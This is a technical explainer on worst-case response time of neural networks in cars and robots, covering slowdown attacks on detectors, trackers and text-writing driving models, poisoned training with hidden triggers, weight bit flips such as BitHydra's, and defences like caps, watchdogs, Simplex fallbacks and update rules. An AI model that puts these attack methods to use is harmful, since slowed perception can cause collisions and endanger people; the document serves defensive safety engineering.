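Slowing a detector down a lot usually makes its detections worse too. Groundswell, a 2026 attack on a small YOLOv5, raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms on a desktop GPU, but the detector then found only 18% of the original objects. Under a milder version of the attack, the detector found 64% of them and took 24.0 ms. Groundswell proposes using a sticker on the lens or a projection onto a surface, but it tests only digitally altered images.

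An independent test suggests that these attacks are less practical than they look. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) tried four of them on 15 YOLO models and found that they did not transfer to other versions or sizes of the detector. They also timed duplicate removal on seven hardware platforms, using artificial sets of boxes. On a GPU, duplicate removal would stay within a time budget of 100 to 500 ms for any number of boxes that the detectors can produce. On a CPU, it could take 2 seconds for YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 boxes, but stayed below 500 ms for YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000.

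This is reassuring for a system with a time limit of 100 ms or more, but the invented car has only 50 ms. At 5 nanoseconds per comparison, 8,000 boxes would take 160 ms, so the car still needs its own cap of 2,000 boxes.

To limit the time spent removing duplicates, a cap on the number of boxes has to apply before the program compares them. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend lowering a common setting for the maximum number of detections. With a value of 10, the attacked detectors returned 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. But Gu and colleagues point out that the program applies this limit only after it has removed the duplicates, so it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. A limit of 10 also discards real objects in any scene with more than ten.

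Retraining can also help. In *Can't Slow me Down*, it raised the speed of an attacked detector on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames per second, or from about 77 to 23 ms per image. The paper also claims a better balance between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attack. Compressing or cleaning the image first loses some detail and takes time, and it works only until the attacker adapts to it. In a test on a network that sends uncertain images to a server, adapted attacks defeated all twelve such methods. A cap does not depend on recognising an attack, and it affects only images that exceed it.

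### Trackers

After detection, many driving systems run a tracker, which follows each object from image to image. It compares every current detection with every track from earlier images, so *M* tracks and *N* detections need *M* × *N* comparisons. It then matches detections to tracks. False tracks created by altered images last for some time, so the tracker can stay slow after the altered images stop.

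*SlowTrack* (2023) exploited this. On average, tracking took 454 times as long and the whole camera pipeline 28 times as long. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *A* times slower, the total grows by a factor of

1 + *f*(*A* − 1).

The two SlowTrack figures are consistent with a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the total time. In the invented car, removing duplicates from 500 boxes takes 0.6 ms of the total 30.6 ms, so this step would have to become about 32 times slower before the network missed its deadline.

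In a driving simulator, SlowTrack made the car crash in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. The attacker had full knowledge of the system, and it is unclear whether the attack would work on a real road. *SlowPerception* (2024) projected patterns into driving scenes and filmed them from the position of a moving car. Perception took 2.5 seconds on average, with about 1,900 tracks in memory. The attack's 97% collision rate also comes from a simulator.

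Tracks can accumulate even when the number of detections per image is limited. Suppose the limit is 300 detections per image and each track lasts for 30 images. Up to 9,000 tracks could then accumulate. A defence called TrackShield (2026) therefore limits the tracks and detections that enter each comparison and deletes tracks that are probably false. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the SlowTrack attack raised the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms, and TrackShield reduced it to 6.3 ms. The share of images that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. On ordinary video, TrackShield lowered the tracker's accuracy score by about one point at a cautious setting and from 57 to 15 at the most aggressive setting. It also does not restore accuracy during the attack, so the car would receive its list of objects quickly, but the list would be unreliable.

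Systems that use newer detectors, which need no duplicate removal, can still be slowed. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked three of these detectors on the same type of board. The detectors' own time stayed within 1% of normal because they process a fixed number of possible objects, but false detections overloaded the tracker. With small alterations, the total time rose by 9 to 47% with one tracker, and no image missed its 33 ms deadline. With alterations four times as strong, the total time with another tracker rose more than thirteenfold, and every image was late. A cap between detector and tracker almost removed the effect of the small alterations, but for one detector it also rejected 58% of the detections in ordinary images. Gu is the first author of *TrackFlood*, *TrackShield* and the survey that describes them, so most of this recent evidence comes from one group.

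### Driving and robot models that write text

A model that writes text before it acts can respond too late if it writes too much. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a driving planner that takes 43 ms without reasoning and 102 ms with ten tokens of reasoning. At that rate, a hundred tokens would take more than 600 ms in total.

*VidDoS* (2026) tested this weakness in models that describe video, including streams from a car's front camera. One fixed visual pattern made three models write more than 200 times as many tokens and take more than 15 times as long. A token limit would have stopped this growth. In the simulated driving system, each decision had to wait for the previous one to finish, so the delays accumulated. *VidDoS* counts the system as safe only if the model's delay leaves a driver 2.72 seconds to take over. The tests used video models in a streaming set-up, not a car on a road.

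Most published attacks on robot models make the model freeze or act wrongly. Gu and colleagues do not count these as attacks on latency because nobody showed that the computation took longer. The clearest recent evidence about what happens when robot and driving models respond late comes from studies that deliberately add a delay. These studies complement the search for the slowest case by showing how slow a network can become before the machine fails.

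*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a simulated car completed at least 92% of its routes with up to 100 ms of added delay. With 200 ms, it completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. The robot arm in *DynamicVLA* (2026) plans 20 steps ahead and normally needs about six steps to compute the next plan. It could take roughly four more steps before it ran out of planned movements and had to wait.

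In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), driving models that use language or predict future scenes took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds per image, compared with 63 to 85 ms for conventional systems. One model collided on 80 to 90% of its simulated routes when it had a 500 ms deadline and the last command was repeated whenever a plan was late. Old camera images did much less harm as long as the model planned with the current speed and position.

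### Altered training data

An attacker who alters the training data or the weights changes the network itself. The slowdown then affects every input, or every input with a certain feature, even though the inputs look normal.

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls a few of the updates during training, for instance because another company trains the network. With 5 to 15% of the updates, the attacker raised energy use by up to 57%, while accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. These figures come from a simulated accelerator that skips zeros, so they do not show that the network would be late on an ordinary GPU, where most of the effect would probably disappear. Cinà and colleagues considered repairing the network by further training too expensive for most users.

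Poisoned training can also lengthen the response time on ordinary hardware if it targets a step whose duration can vary. Researchers have trained detectors to produce too many boxes whenever the image contains a particular feature, and a driving model to write very long answers whenever the image contains a certain kind of reflection. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include these features, so the network seems accurate and fast.

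Harmless fine-tuning usually has little effect on response time. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* measured a change of 0.18% for one driving model. Another became 13.3% slower because its developers kept the newly trained weights in separate layers instead of merging them into the network. An unexplained slowdown after training by an outside company therefore deserves investigation.

### Altered weights

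SkipSponge (2025) changes some of the biases in a trained network. The attack needs less than 1% of the training data and raises energy use by 1.4 to 13.1%, depending on the network and the data. Common repairs, such as pruning or adding small random changes to the weights, do not remove the effect unless the defender applies them to the biases. As with sponge poisoning, the result concerns energy, and an increase of this size would seldom cause an overrun.

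Flipped bits can have a far larger effect. In a detector, 31 deliberately chosen flips increased the response time by as much as 71.6 ms, a 20-fold increase measured on a real device. In *BitHydra* (2025), a single flip in the language model Llama3-8B made every test prompt run to the maximum output length. Across ten language models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, one to four flips were enough. The accidental flips described earlier would hardly ever hit these bits, so an attacker has to choose them, and needs either physical access to the computer or a program running on it.

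Integrity checks, such as the checksums described earlier, can reveal altered weights without reducing accuracy. Checking only at start-up does not affect the braking deadline but misses later bit flips, while any check during driving has to fit within the time limit. A simple checksum is enough to detect accidental changes, but detecting deliberate ones requires a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, stored where the attacker cannot replace it. No integrity check detects poisoned training, because the fingerprint is then computed from weights that are already bad.

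Caps work against all of these changes. BitHydra's altered models still stop at a token limit set outside the network, and the program limits how many boxes a poisoned detector can pass to the comparisons. The answer may be useless, but it does not delay the rest of the system.

### A test plan

When a step has a cap, the quickest test is to skip the search and force the step to its limit. For the invented car, the team can feed 2,000 artificial, non-overlapping boxes into duplicate removal and time it, much as Monteuuis and colleagues did. The team then searches realistic scenes to find out how often the network reaches the cap and whether it loses real objects when it does.

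| Type of network | What the search should maximise | Limit to force |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers on an ordinary GPU | Nothing in the input; vary load and temperature | None |
| Fixed layers on a chip that skips zeros | Active neurons, starting with plain images | No zeros to skip |
| Early exits | Exits not taken | Last exit |
| Iterative network | Rounds or solver steps | Maximum number of rounds |
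| Network that grows during use | Stored nodes | Full memory |
| Detector with duplicate removal | Boxes that enter the comparisons | Cap before the comparisons |
| Detector with tracker | Tracks kept over a whole video sequence | Caps on tracks and detections |
| Model that writes tokens | Tokens before the action | Token limit |
| Model that refines an action in steps | Steps, if their number can vary | Maximum number of steps |

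The last two rows both include robot models. According to *VLALagBench* (2026), π0 and GR00T N1 refine their actions in repeated steps, while OpenVLA outputs its actions as tokens.

The team also has to search the complete system, because an input can stay within every cap and still make the total time too long. When TrackShield's designers added a step that recognises objects by their appearance, the caps still worked, but the new step ran before them and took almost all of the 10.9 seconds that tracking needed under attack. In AESOP, a 2026 study of systems made of several networks, a search over the whole chain increased the number of operations 2,407-fold, while the best attack on a single network increased it 117-fold.

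Every slow input should then go into a permanent test set, which the team times on the target device under full load. After the network is retrained or its thresholds change, the old inputs may no longer be the slowest, so the team has to repeat the search as well as the timing. A new compiled engine with the same weights and number format should produce nearly the same counts, so it is normally enough to time the saved inputs and the forced limits again.

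## Keeping the limit in service: monitors, fallbacks and updates

Proofs, timing tests and searches are valid only for the software version, load and temperature that the engineers assumed. In service, a car's computer may run hotter, run new programs alongside the network or receive new network weights. The car therefore needs a monitor that detects late outputs and a fallback that can act in the time left. After each update, the engineers have to know which parts of their timing evidence are still valid.

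### Detecting a late output

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reaction, such as a restart, unless the program it monitors signals in time. A simple watchdog shows only that the program is still running. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023), part of a software standard for cars, adds finer checks. Developers mark important places in a program as checkpoints, and the program reports to the watchdog manager at each one.

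Deadline supervision compares the time between two checkpoints with a minimum and a maximum. For the invented car, the first checkpoint would be the arrival of an image, the second would be the moment the planning software can read the list of objects, and the maximum would be 50 ms. A minimum is useful because a network that normally takes 30 ms but finishes in 2 ms has probably skipped some of its work. The manager must also raise an alarm if the program never reaches the second checkpoint. AUTOSAR's change history lists this time-out detection as an enhancement from 2019.

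If the camera stops sending images, the program never reaches the first checkpoint, so no deadline starts. Alive supervision covers this case by counting how often a periodic program reaches a checkpoint in a given time. The car's network should deliver ten outputs every 500 ms. Counting outputs over a 500 ms period is too slow to be the only check, though, because the car travels 10 m in that time. AUTOSAR's remaining check, logical supervision, checks that the program reaches its checkpoints in a permitted order, so it could detect a run that skipped duplicate removal.

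An output can also arrive on time but be out of date. A program that sends the same list of objects every 50 ms passes both timing checks, so each output should carry the number and capture time of the image it came from.

In the braking example, the network and its fallback together have 70 ms. A timer that expires at 50 ms and a fallback that needs 20 ms just meet this allowance, provided that the timer starts the fallback at once. But many monitors run periodically and look at the elapsed time on each run. If the monitor runs every 10 ms and one check comes just before the 50 ms are up, the next comes at almost 60 ms. The fallback then finishes at almost 80 ms, and the car has travelled up to 20 cm too far. With *W* for the timer setting, *P* for the interval between checks and *F* for the fallback's longest response time, the requirement is

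*W* + *P* + *F* ≤ 70 ms.

Lowering *W* to 40 ms would satisfy the formula but cause false alarms, because the earlier analysis allows the network up to 49 ms. Setting *W* to 49 ms and checking every 1 ms satisfies the formula exactly. A hardware timer that interrupts the processor avoids nearly all of the wait between checks.

Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, propose configuring the watchdog from the timing guarantees of the software that runs the networks. The guaranteed time is the shortest sensible setting, since anything shorter would interrupt healthy runs. The longest acceptable setting is the time the hazard allows. If the guaranteed time is longer than that, no setting can meet both limits.

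### Keeping the monitor independent

A timer inside the network's own program stops when that program hangs. A timer in a separate program on the same processor is only slightly better, because an overload can delay both programs. If the timer counts clock cycles, a 50 ms timeout takes 100 ms when the chip slows to half speed. An external watchdog can respond even when the system is unresponsive, according to documentation from CentOS, a Linux project.

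AUTOSAR guards against a failure of the watchdog manager itself. The manager regularly sets a counter, and a driver program lowers the counter each time it signals a hardware watchdog. If the manager stops, the counter reaches zero, the driver stops signalling and the hardware resets the processor. With a counter of 3, a signal every 10 ms and a hardware time-out of 20 ms (invented figures), the reset comes about 50 ms after the manager last set the counter. The restart can bring the network back, but it can take seconds on a computer that runs Linux, so another device has to brake the car in the meantime.

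The monitor can also be late. If its processor is busy, an output that arrived on time may wait unread and cause a false alarm. If the receiving hardware stamps each message with its arrival time, the monitor can distinguish a late output from one it read late.

A command to stop the network after an overrun may have to wait for the same busy processor, so it is safer to block the network's path to the brakes. Suppose the fallback has started braking when the network delivers a late list, based on an image from before the obstacle came into view. If the planning software accepted that list, it might release the brakes. A gate outside the network's processor should therefore discard every output that has missed its deadline. In Biondi and colleagues' design, only the safety-critical part of the system can reach the actuators.

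### Reusing the last output

The fastest response to a missing output is to reuse the previous one. This works well for objects the network has already found, because the planning software can correct their distances for the car's movement. At 20 m/s, the correction for a stationary object is 1 m per missed image.

Reusing the old list is dangerous when a new obstacle appears. If the network is late on the first image that shows the obstacle, the old list does not contain it, and braking starts 50 ms later. At 20 m/s, the car travels 1 m in that time. The 20 ms of spare time offsets 0.4 m of this, and the reserve offsets another 0.4 m. The car is therefore 0.2 m short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s (6 km/h).

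Old data also become less accurate. *Checkpointing Period Optimization of Distributed Fail-Operational Automotive Applications* (2021) examined a program that maps its surroundings and locates itself on the map. The program's accuracy depended on the age of the saved data from which a backup copy resumed. Designers should therefore set a maximum age for reused outputs, no greater than the number of consecutive misses the vehicle can tolerate. For the invented car, that limit is three images at 19 m/s and none at 20 m/s.

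### Taking an answer from a network run in stages

A network with early exits can deliver a provisional answer when time is short. The earlier example had exits at 14, 28 and 44 ms. If an image waits 20 ms for the processor, a full run finishes after 64 ms, but the answer from the second exit is ready after 48 ms.

Dividing a network into stages of several layers each also lets urgent work interrupt less urgent work. Most software for neural networks runs each network to the end without interruption. If a network that reads road signs has just begun a 40 ms run, an urgent detection task that needs 10 ms finishes only after 50 ms. Engineers call this priority inversion. If the road-sign network has four stages of 10 ms, the urgent task can start after the current stage, so it waits at most 10 ms and finishes within 20 ms. Switching between networks adds slightly to these times.

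Perception software can apply the same idea to parts of an image. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distances to objects, and the software marks their positions in the camera image. The network then processes a separate cut-out for each object, nearest first. When the processor is busy, the software processes distant objects less often.

However, distance alone is a crude measure of urgency. At 10 m/s, the car will reach a parked vehicle 20 m ahead in 2 seconds. An oncoming vehicle 40 m away, closing at 30 m/s, will reach the car in 1.3 seconds, but the rule puts the parked vehicle first. Ranking objects by time to possible collision would avoid this mistake, although the software would also have to estimate their speeds.

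A provisional answer is dangerous when an object is hard to recognise, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, because the early stages may miss it. The planning software should not treat the road as clear based on such an answer. Staging also does not help if the delay occurs before the first exit, for instance because the GPU has stopped responding.

### Switching to a simpler controller or stopping

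The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A safety monitor uses the capable controller as long as the simple one could still recover from the current state. In the invented car, the fallback might be a radar that triggers braking for any large object in the car's path.

The simpler controller can fail if both controllers depend on the same faulty part, such as a camera. It can also take over too late. Biondi and colleagues note that late detection may leave only enough time to bring the system to a safe stop, while an earlier warning might let it keep operating. They therefore suggest an optional simulator that predicts the effects of the network's commands. But the simulator needs a second copy of the networks, which could cause overruns if it runs on the same processor as the first.

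For a slow robot in a corridor, stopping is usually the best response. But *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that a system has to keep operating after a failure if switching it off does not immediately lead to a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. If one image in 1,000 were late and the invented car made an emergency stop each time, it would brake needlessly about every 50 seconds.

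A car can combine these responses. After one late image, it could rely on the radar. After several, it could also slow from 20 to 19 m/s, which raises the spare time from 20 to 189 ms. If the overruns continue, it could pull over at the next safe place. The fallback has to work throughout this period, but according to the same source, a fallback's functions and operating time are limited.

### A hypervisor between the network and the motors

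*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, 2026) describes such a fallback, built on the same chip as the network. A program called a hypervisor divided the computer into two virtual machines, each with its own processor cores and memory. One ran the neural network under Linux, and the other ran the simple controller, the safety monitor and the software that drives the motors. The hypervisor can also reserve parts of the cache and memory bandwidth, which limits how much a busy network can slow the safety functions.

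In the first test, a network with 769 weights and biases balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm. The control program ran every 4 ms, and the safety monitor every 2 ms. The monitor checked whether the network had delivered a fresh command. It also calculated an index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its arm. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover. At 1 the monitor switched to the simple controller, and it switched back only when the index fell to 0.1. Without this gap, the system might switch back and forth rapidly.

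The team measured the following times in 10,000 samples.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Calculate the index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Choose the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Send the state to the network | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Whole loop, including the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

Nesti and colleagues' measurements and task periods suggest that the simple controller would take over within about 6 ms, although they give no single figure for the switching time. The first five steps together take less than 13 microseconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the next scheduled run. The monitor may need up to 2 ms to detect a missing command, and the control program may not run for another 4 ms. The switch would be faster if the two programs were synchronised.

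The network's slowest loop finished only 24 microseconds before the end of the 4 ms period. The 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds of operation, so the true overrun rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or one every 13 seconds. The fallback makes such overruns tolerable, but if they were frequent, the simple controller would be in control much of the time.

A wrong command can also push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor runs again. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the state one step ahead. The team left out this prediction because they had limited time and computing resources, and because their estimate of the region was cautious. They never saw this failure in their experiments.

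In the second test, a small rover drove along a corridor. Its safety functions used LiDAR measurements, which arrived every 100 ms. As the rover approached an obstacle, they limited its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person confirmed that it could continue. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within the 100 ms period. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, the rover would travel about 30 cm in that time. Communication between the two virtual machines added little delay, as more than 99% of 10,000 round trips took 10 microseconds or less.

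These experiments support the basic design, but none of those described deliberately delayed the network. The team tested the fallback with a push, sudden obstacles and a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands. Both networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores, so it is uncertain how well the timing would hold with a large network on an accelerator. Everything runs on one chip, so a power failure could stop both the network and its fallback. Three members of the team hold shares in Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor.

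### Bounding the time to switch over

Some systems keep a backup copy of a program on another computer. If the first computer fails, the backup takes over, which engineers call failover. *Worst-Case Failover Timing Analysis of Distributed Fail-Operational Automotive Applications* (Weiss, Elsabbahy and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal method for calculating the longest time failover can take.

In randomised experiments on a hardware platform, with a neural network distributed over several devices, the slowest results came within 6.0% of the method's calculated bound. For a bound of 20 ms, that would be a measured time of 18.8 ms. A bound this close to the measurements wastes little of the available time. The experiments alone cannot prove the bound, which depends on an accurate model of the system.

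Failover is difficult to fit into the hypothetical car's 20 ms. If the backup had to load 30 MB of weights from storage at 500 MB per second, loading alone would take 60 ms. Even with the weights in memory, a second copy of the network would need about 30 ms to process the image. The copy could help only if it processed every image in parallel with the first. A simple radar program needs much less computation and can still finish within 20 ms.

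Weiss and colleagues developed their method partly because car makers regularly send software updates over the air. An update can change how long programs take or which computer runs them. The analysis is automatic, so the car can repeat it while the system is running and check whether failover would still be fast enough.

### Which timing evidence an update invalidates

Some timing evidence can remain valid after an update. For example, a proven bound for a network with fixed layers can still hold after retraining. But most teams rely on measurements and have to repeat more of their work.

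| Change | Timing evidence that no longer holds | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Counts of boxes, exits or tokens; fitted distributions; list of slowest inputs | Search for slow inputs; full-length timing test; accuracy with the caps in place |
| Pruning | The same, plus layer times and any proven bound if the code changes | Time each layer, then repeat the tests for new weights |
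| Number format | All execution times and any proven bound; box counts may also shift | Look for layers in the wrong format, then repeat the tests for new weights |
| Compiler or rebuilt engine | All execution times; any proven bound if the instructions change | Saved slow inputs; forced limits; full-length timing test |
| Hardware | All times, including those of the monitor and fallback | All timing tests, under full load and at the highest permitted temperature |
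| Learning in use | Anything that depends on the current weights or size of the network | Time the largest permitted network while it is learning, before release |

The full-length test for the invented car takes 42 hours. The team has to run it even after a rebuild with unchanged weights, because two inference engines built from the same model can run at different speeds. An update to another program can also make the network late by adding load to the chip. The execution time measured with the network running alone is then still valid, but the team has to repeat the response-time analysis or the tests under load.

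Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for the safety arguments that accompany such changes. They ask separately whether the agreed change is adequate, whether the developers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and whether the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. This division is useful for timing. For example, a new engine may pass every laboratory test, but the car may then rebuild it at start-up and run a version that nobody has timed. The car should therefore compare the engine's fingerprint with the approved one before it switches on the braking function.

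Bloomfield and colleagues also ask developers to write down "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not be justified. For the claim that an updated detector meets its deadline, one defeater would be that the test images contained too few objects. The developers could answer it by timing the detector with as many artificial boxes as the cap allows.

Releasing an update to some cars first can reveal delays that a laboratory test would take a long time to find. A thousand cars process 72 million images an hour, so a delay that affects one image in 100,000 would occur about 720 times an hour. But the drivers of those cars bear the risk. It is safer to run the new network alongside the old one without letting the new one control the brakes. This works well for comparing detections and box counts, but less well for measuring response time. If the two networks share a chip, they slow each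 other down, and the old one could start to miss its deadlines.

### Recording how often a network reaches its limits

Capping the number of candidate boxes protects the deadline, but anyone who looks only at response times can then miss a change in the network. Suppose the invented car's network takes 30 ms to run its layers and compares at most 2,000 boxes. The table shows invented measurements from the same recorded drives before and after retraining.

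| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median execution time | 30.6 ms | 30.6 ms |
| 99.9th percentile | 40.0 ms | 40.0 ms |
| Overruns | 0 | 0 |
| Images that reach the cap | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Typical number of boxes in those images | 2,100 | 3,500 |

The main timing figures are the same before and after retraining. The mean rises by about 0.06 ms, which normal variation would hide. But the network now reaches the cap four times as often, and in a typical image that reaches it, the program discards 1,500 boxes instead of 100. Some of the discarded boxes may belong to real objects. Without the cap, these images would have taken about 41 ms before retraining and 61 ms afterwards, so the overruns would have revealed the change.

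The car should therefore count how often the network reaches the cap and how many boxes the program discards. The same applies to limits on tokens, solver steps and tracks. Each record should include the software version, chip temperature and clock speed. Simple counters are enough, and they add much less load than saving every image.

These counts can rise because the car drove through more crowded streets, even if the network has not changed. Engineers can check this by running both versions on the same recorded scenes, as in the table. If the old version reaches the cap as often as the new one on the new scenes, the traffic caused the rise. Engineers may still need to raise the cap or find a faster way to remove duplicates, because the program discards the boxes whatever the cause.

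### Freezing a network or letting it learn

Freezing a network means fixing its weights and structure at release. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this makes a safety argument easier. Their criteria require a network to represent the intended function, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs and produce no hazardous outputs. Repeatable behaviour means that further learning must not make a correct answer wrong. If the network learns only during development, later changes cannot invalidate the argument.

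Kurd and Kelly acknowledge that such a restriction could limit the network's performance too much. Learning in use is most valuable when a system faces conditions that its developers could not reproduce in training. NASA's F-15 networks, for example, learned how damage changed the aircraft's response to its controls. A frozen network might have continued to treat a damaged aircraft as intact.

These four criteria do not cover timing. They define a network's behaviour by the outputs it gives for particular inputs, so a network that took ten times as long to give the same outputs would still meet them. A designer who uses them has to add a separate deadline requirement.

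Limiting a learning network's computing time is easier than ensuring that its answers remain correct. Suppose the network can store at most 500 nodes, and the engineers have proved a time limit that holds when it is full and learning is active. Nothing it learns can make it exceed that limit, but it could still learn to give wrong answers. Correctness is therefore a stronger reason than timing to freeze the network.

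This reasoning works only if the time limit comes from analysis or from tests that force every variable step to its maximum. If the evidence is a 42-hour test of one version, every learning step creates a version that nobody has tested.

The invented car has almost no time to learn while driving. The network's response time can already reach 49 ms, so a learning program that delayed it by more than 1 ms could cause an overrun. Learning while driving would therefore need another processor, which could replace the weights between two images. The car could also learn while parked and measure the network's response time on the saved slow inputs before using the new weights. But each car would then have its own version of the network, so a successful test on one car would provide little evidence about the others.

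### What the rules on updates require

The main rules on updates require manufacturers to assess what a change affects, and that assessment must cover timing if timing matters for safety. The rules do not set response times in milliseconds.

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers of road vehicles to have a software update management system, which an approval authority or its technical service assesses. For each update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether the change affects any type-approved system or any other system the vehicle needs to operate safely. It must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

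An update to the invented car's detector clearly affects emergency braking, so its timing tests belong in these records. An engine that the car rebuilds by itself is harder to deal with because the manufacturer has not sent an update, and its usual process might miss the rebuild even though the network's response time has changed. The simplest solution is to prevent automatic rebuilds.

In the United States, the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans describes how a medical device manufacturer can get certain changes authorised in advance. The plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

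Under this arrangement, the plan needs to cover timing from the start. For a device with a 100 ms deadline, the plan could allow a retrained version only if it meets the deadline in a stated number of runs on the real hardware under full load. If the plan contained only accuracy criteria, a more accurate but slower network could pass.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes are not substantial if the provider defined them in advance, the original assessment covered them and the technical documentation describes them.

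For a learning network in a high-risk medical device, the provider could therefore document the maximum number of nodes, the permitted changes to the weights and the tests that each new version must pass. It is less clear whether an unplanned slowdown counts as a substantial modification. The Act requires accuracy and robustness but does not specify a response time, so the answer would depend on whether the slowdown affects compliance with those requirements. The Act affects cars less directly, because most of its high-risk requirements apply to them only through later changes to vehicle-approval law.
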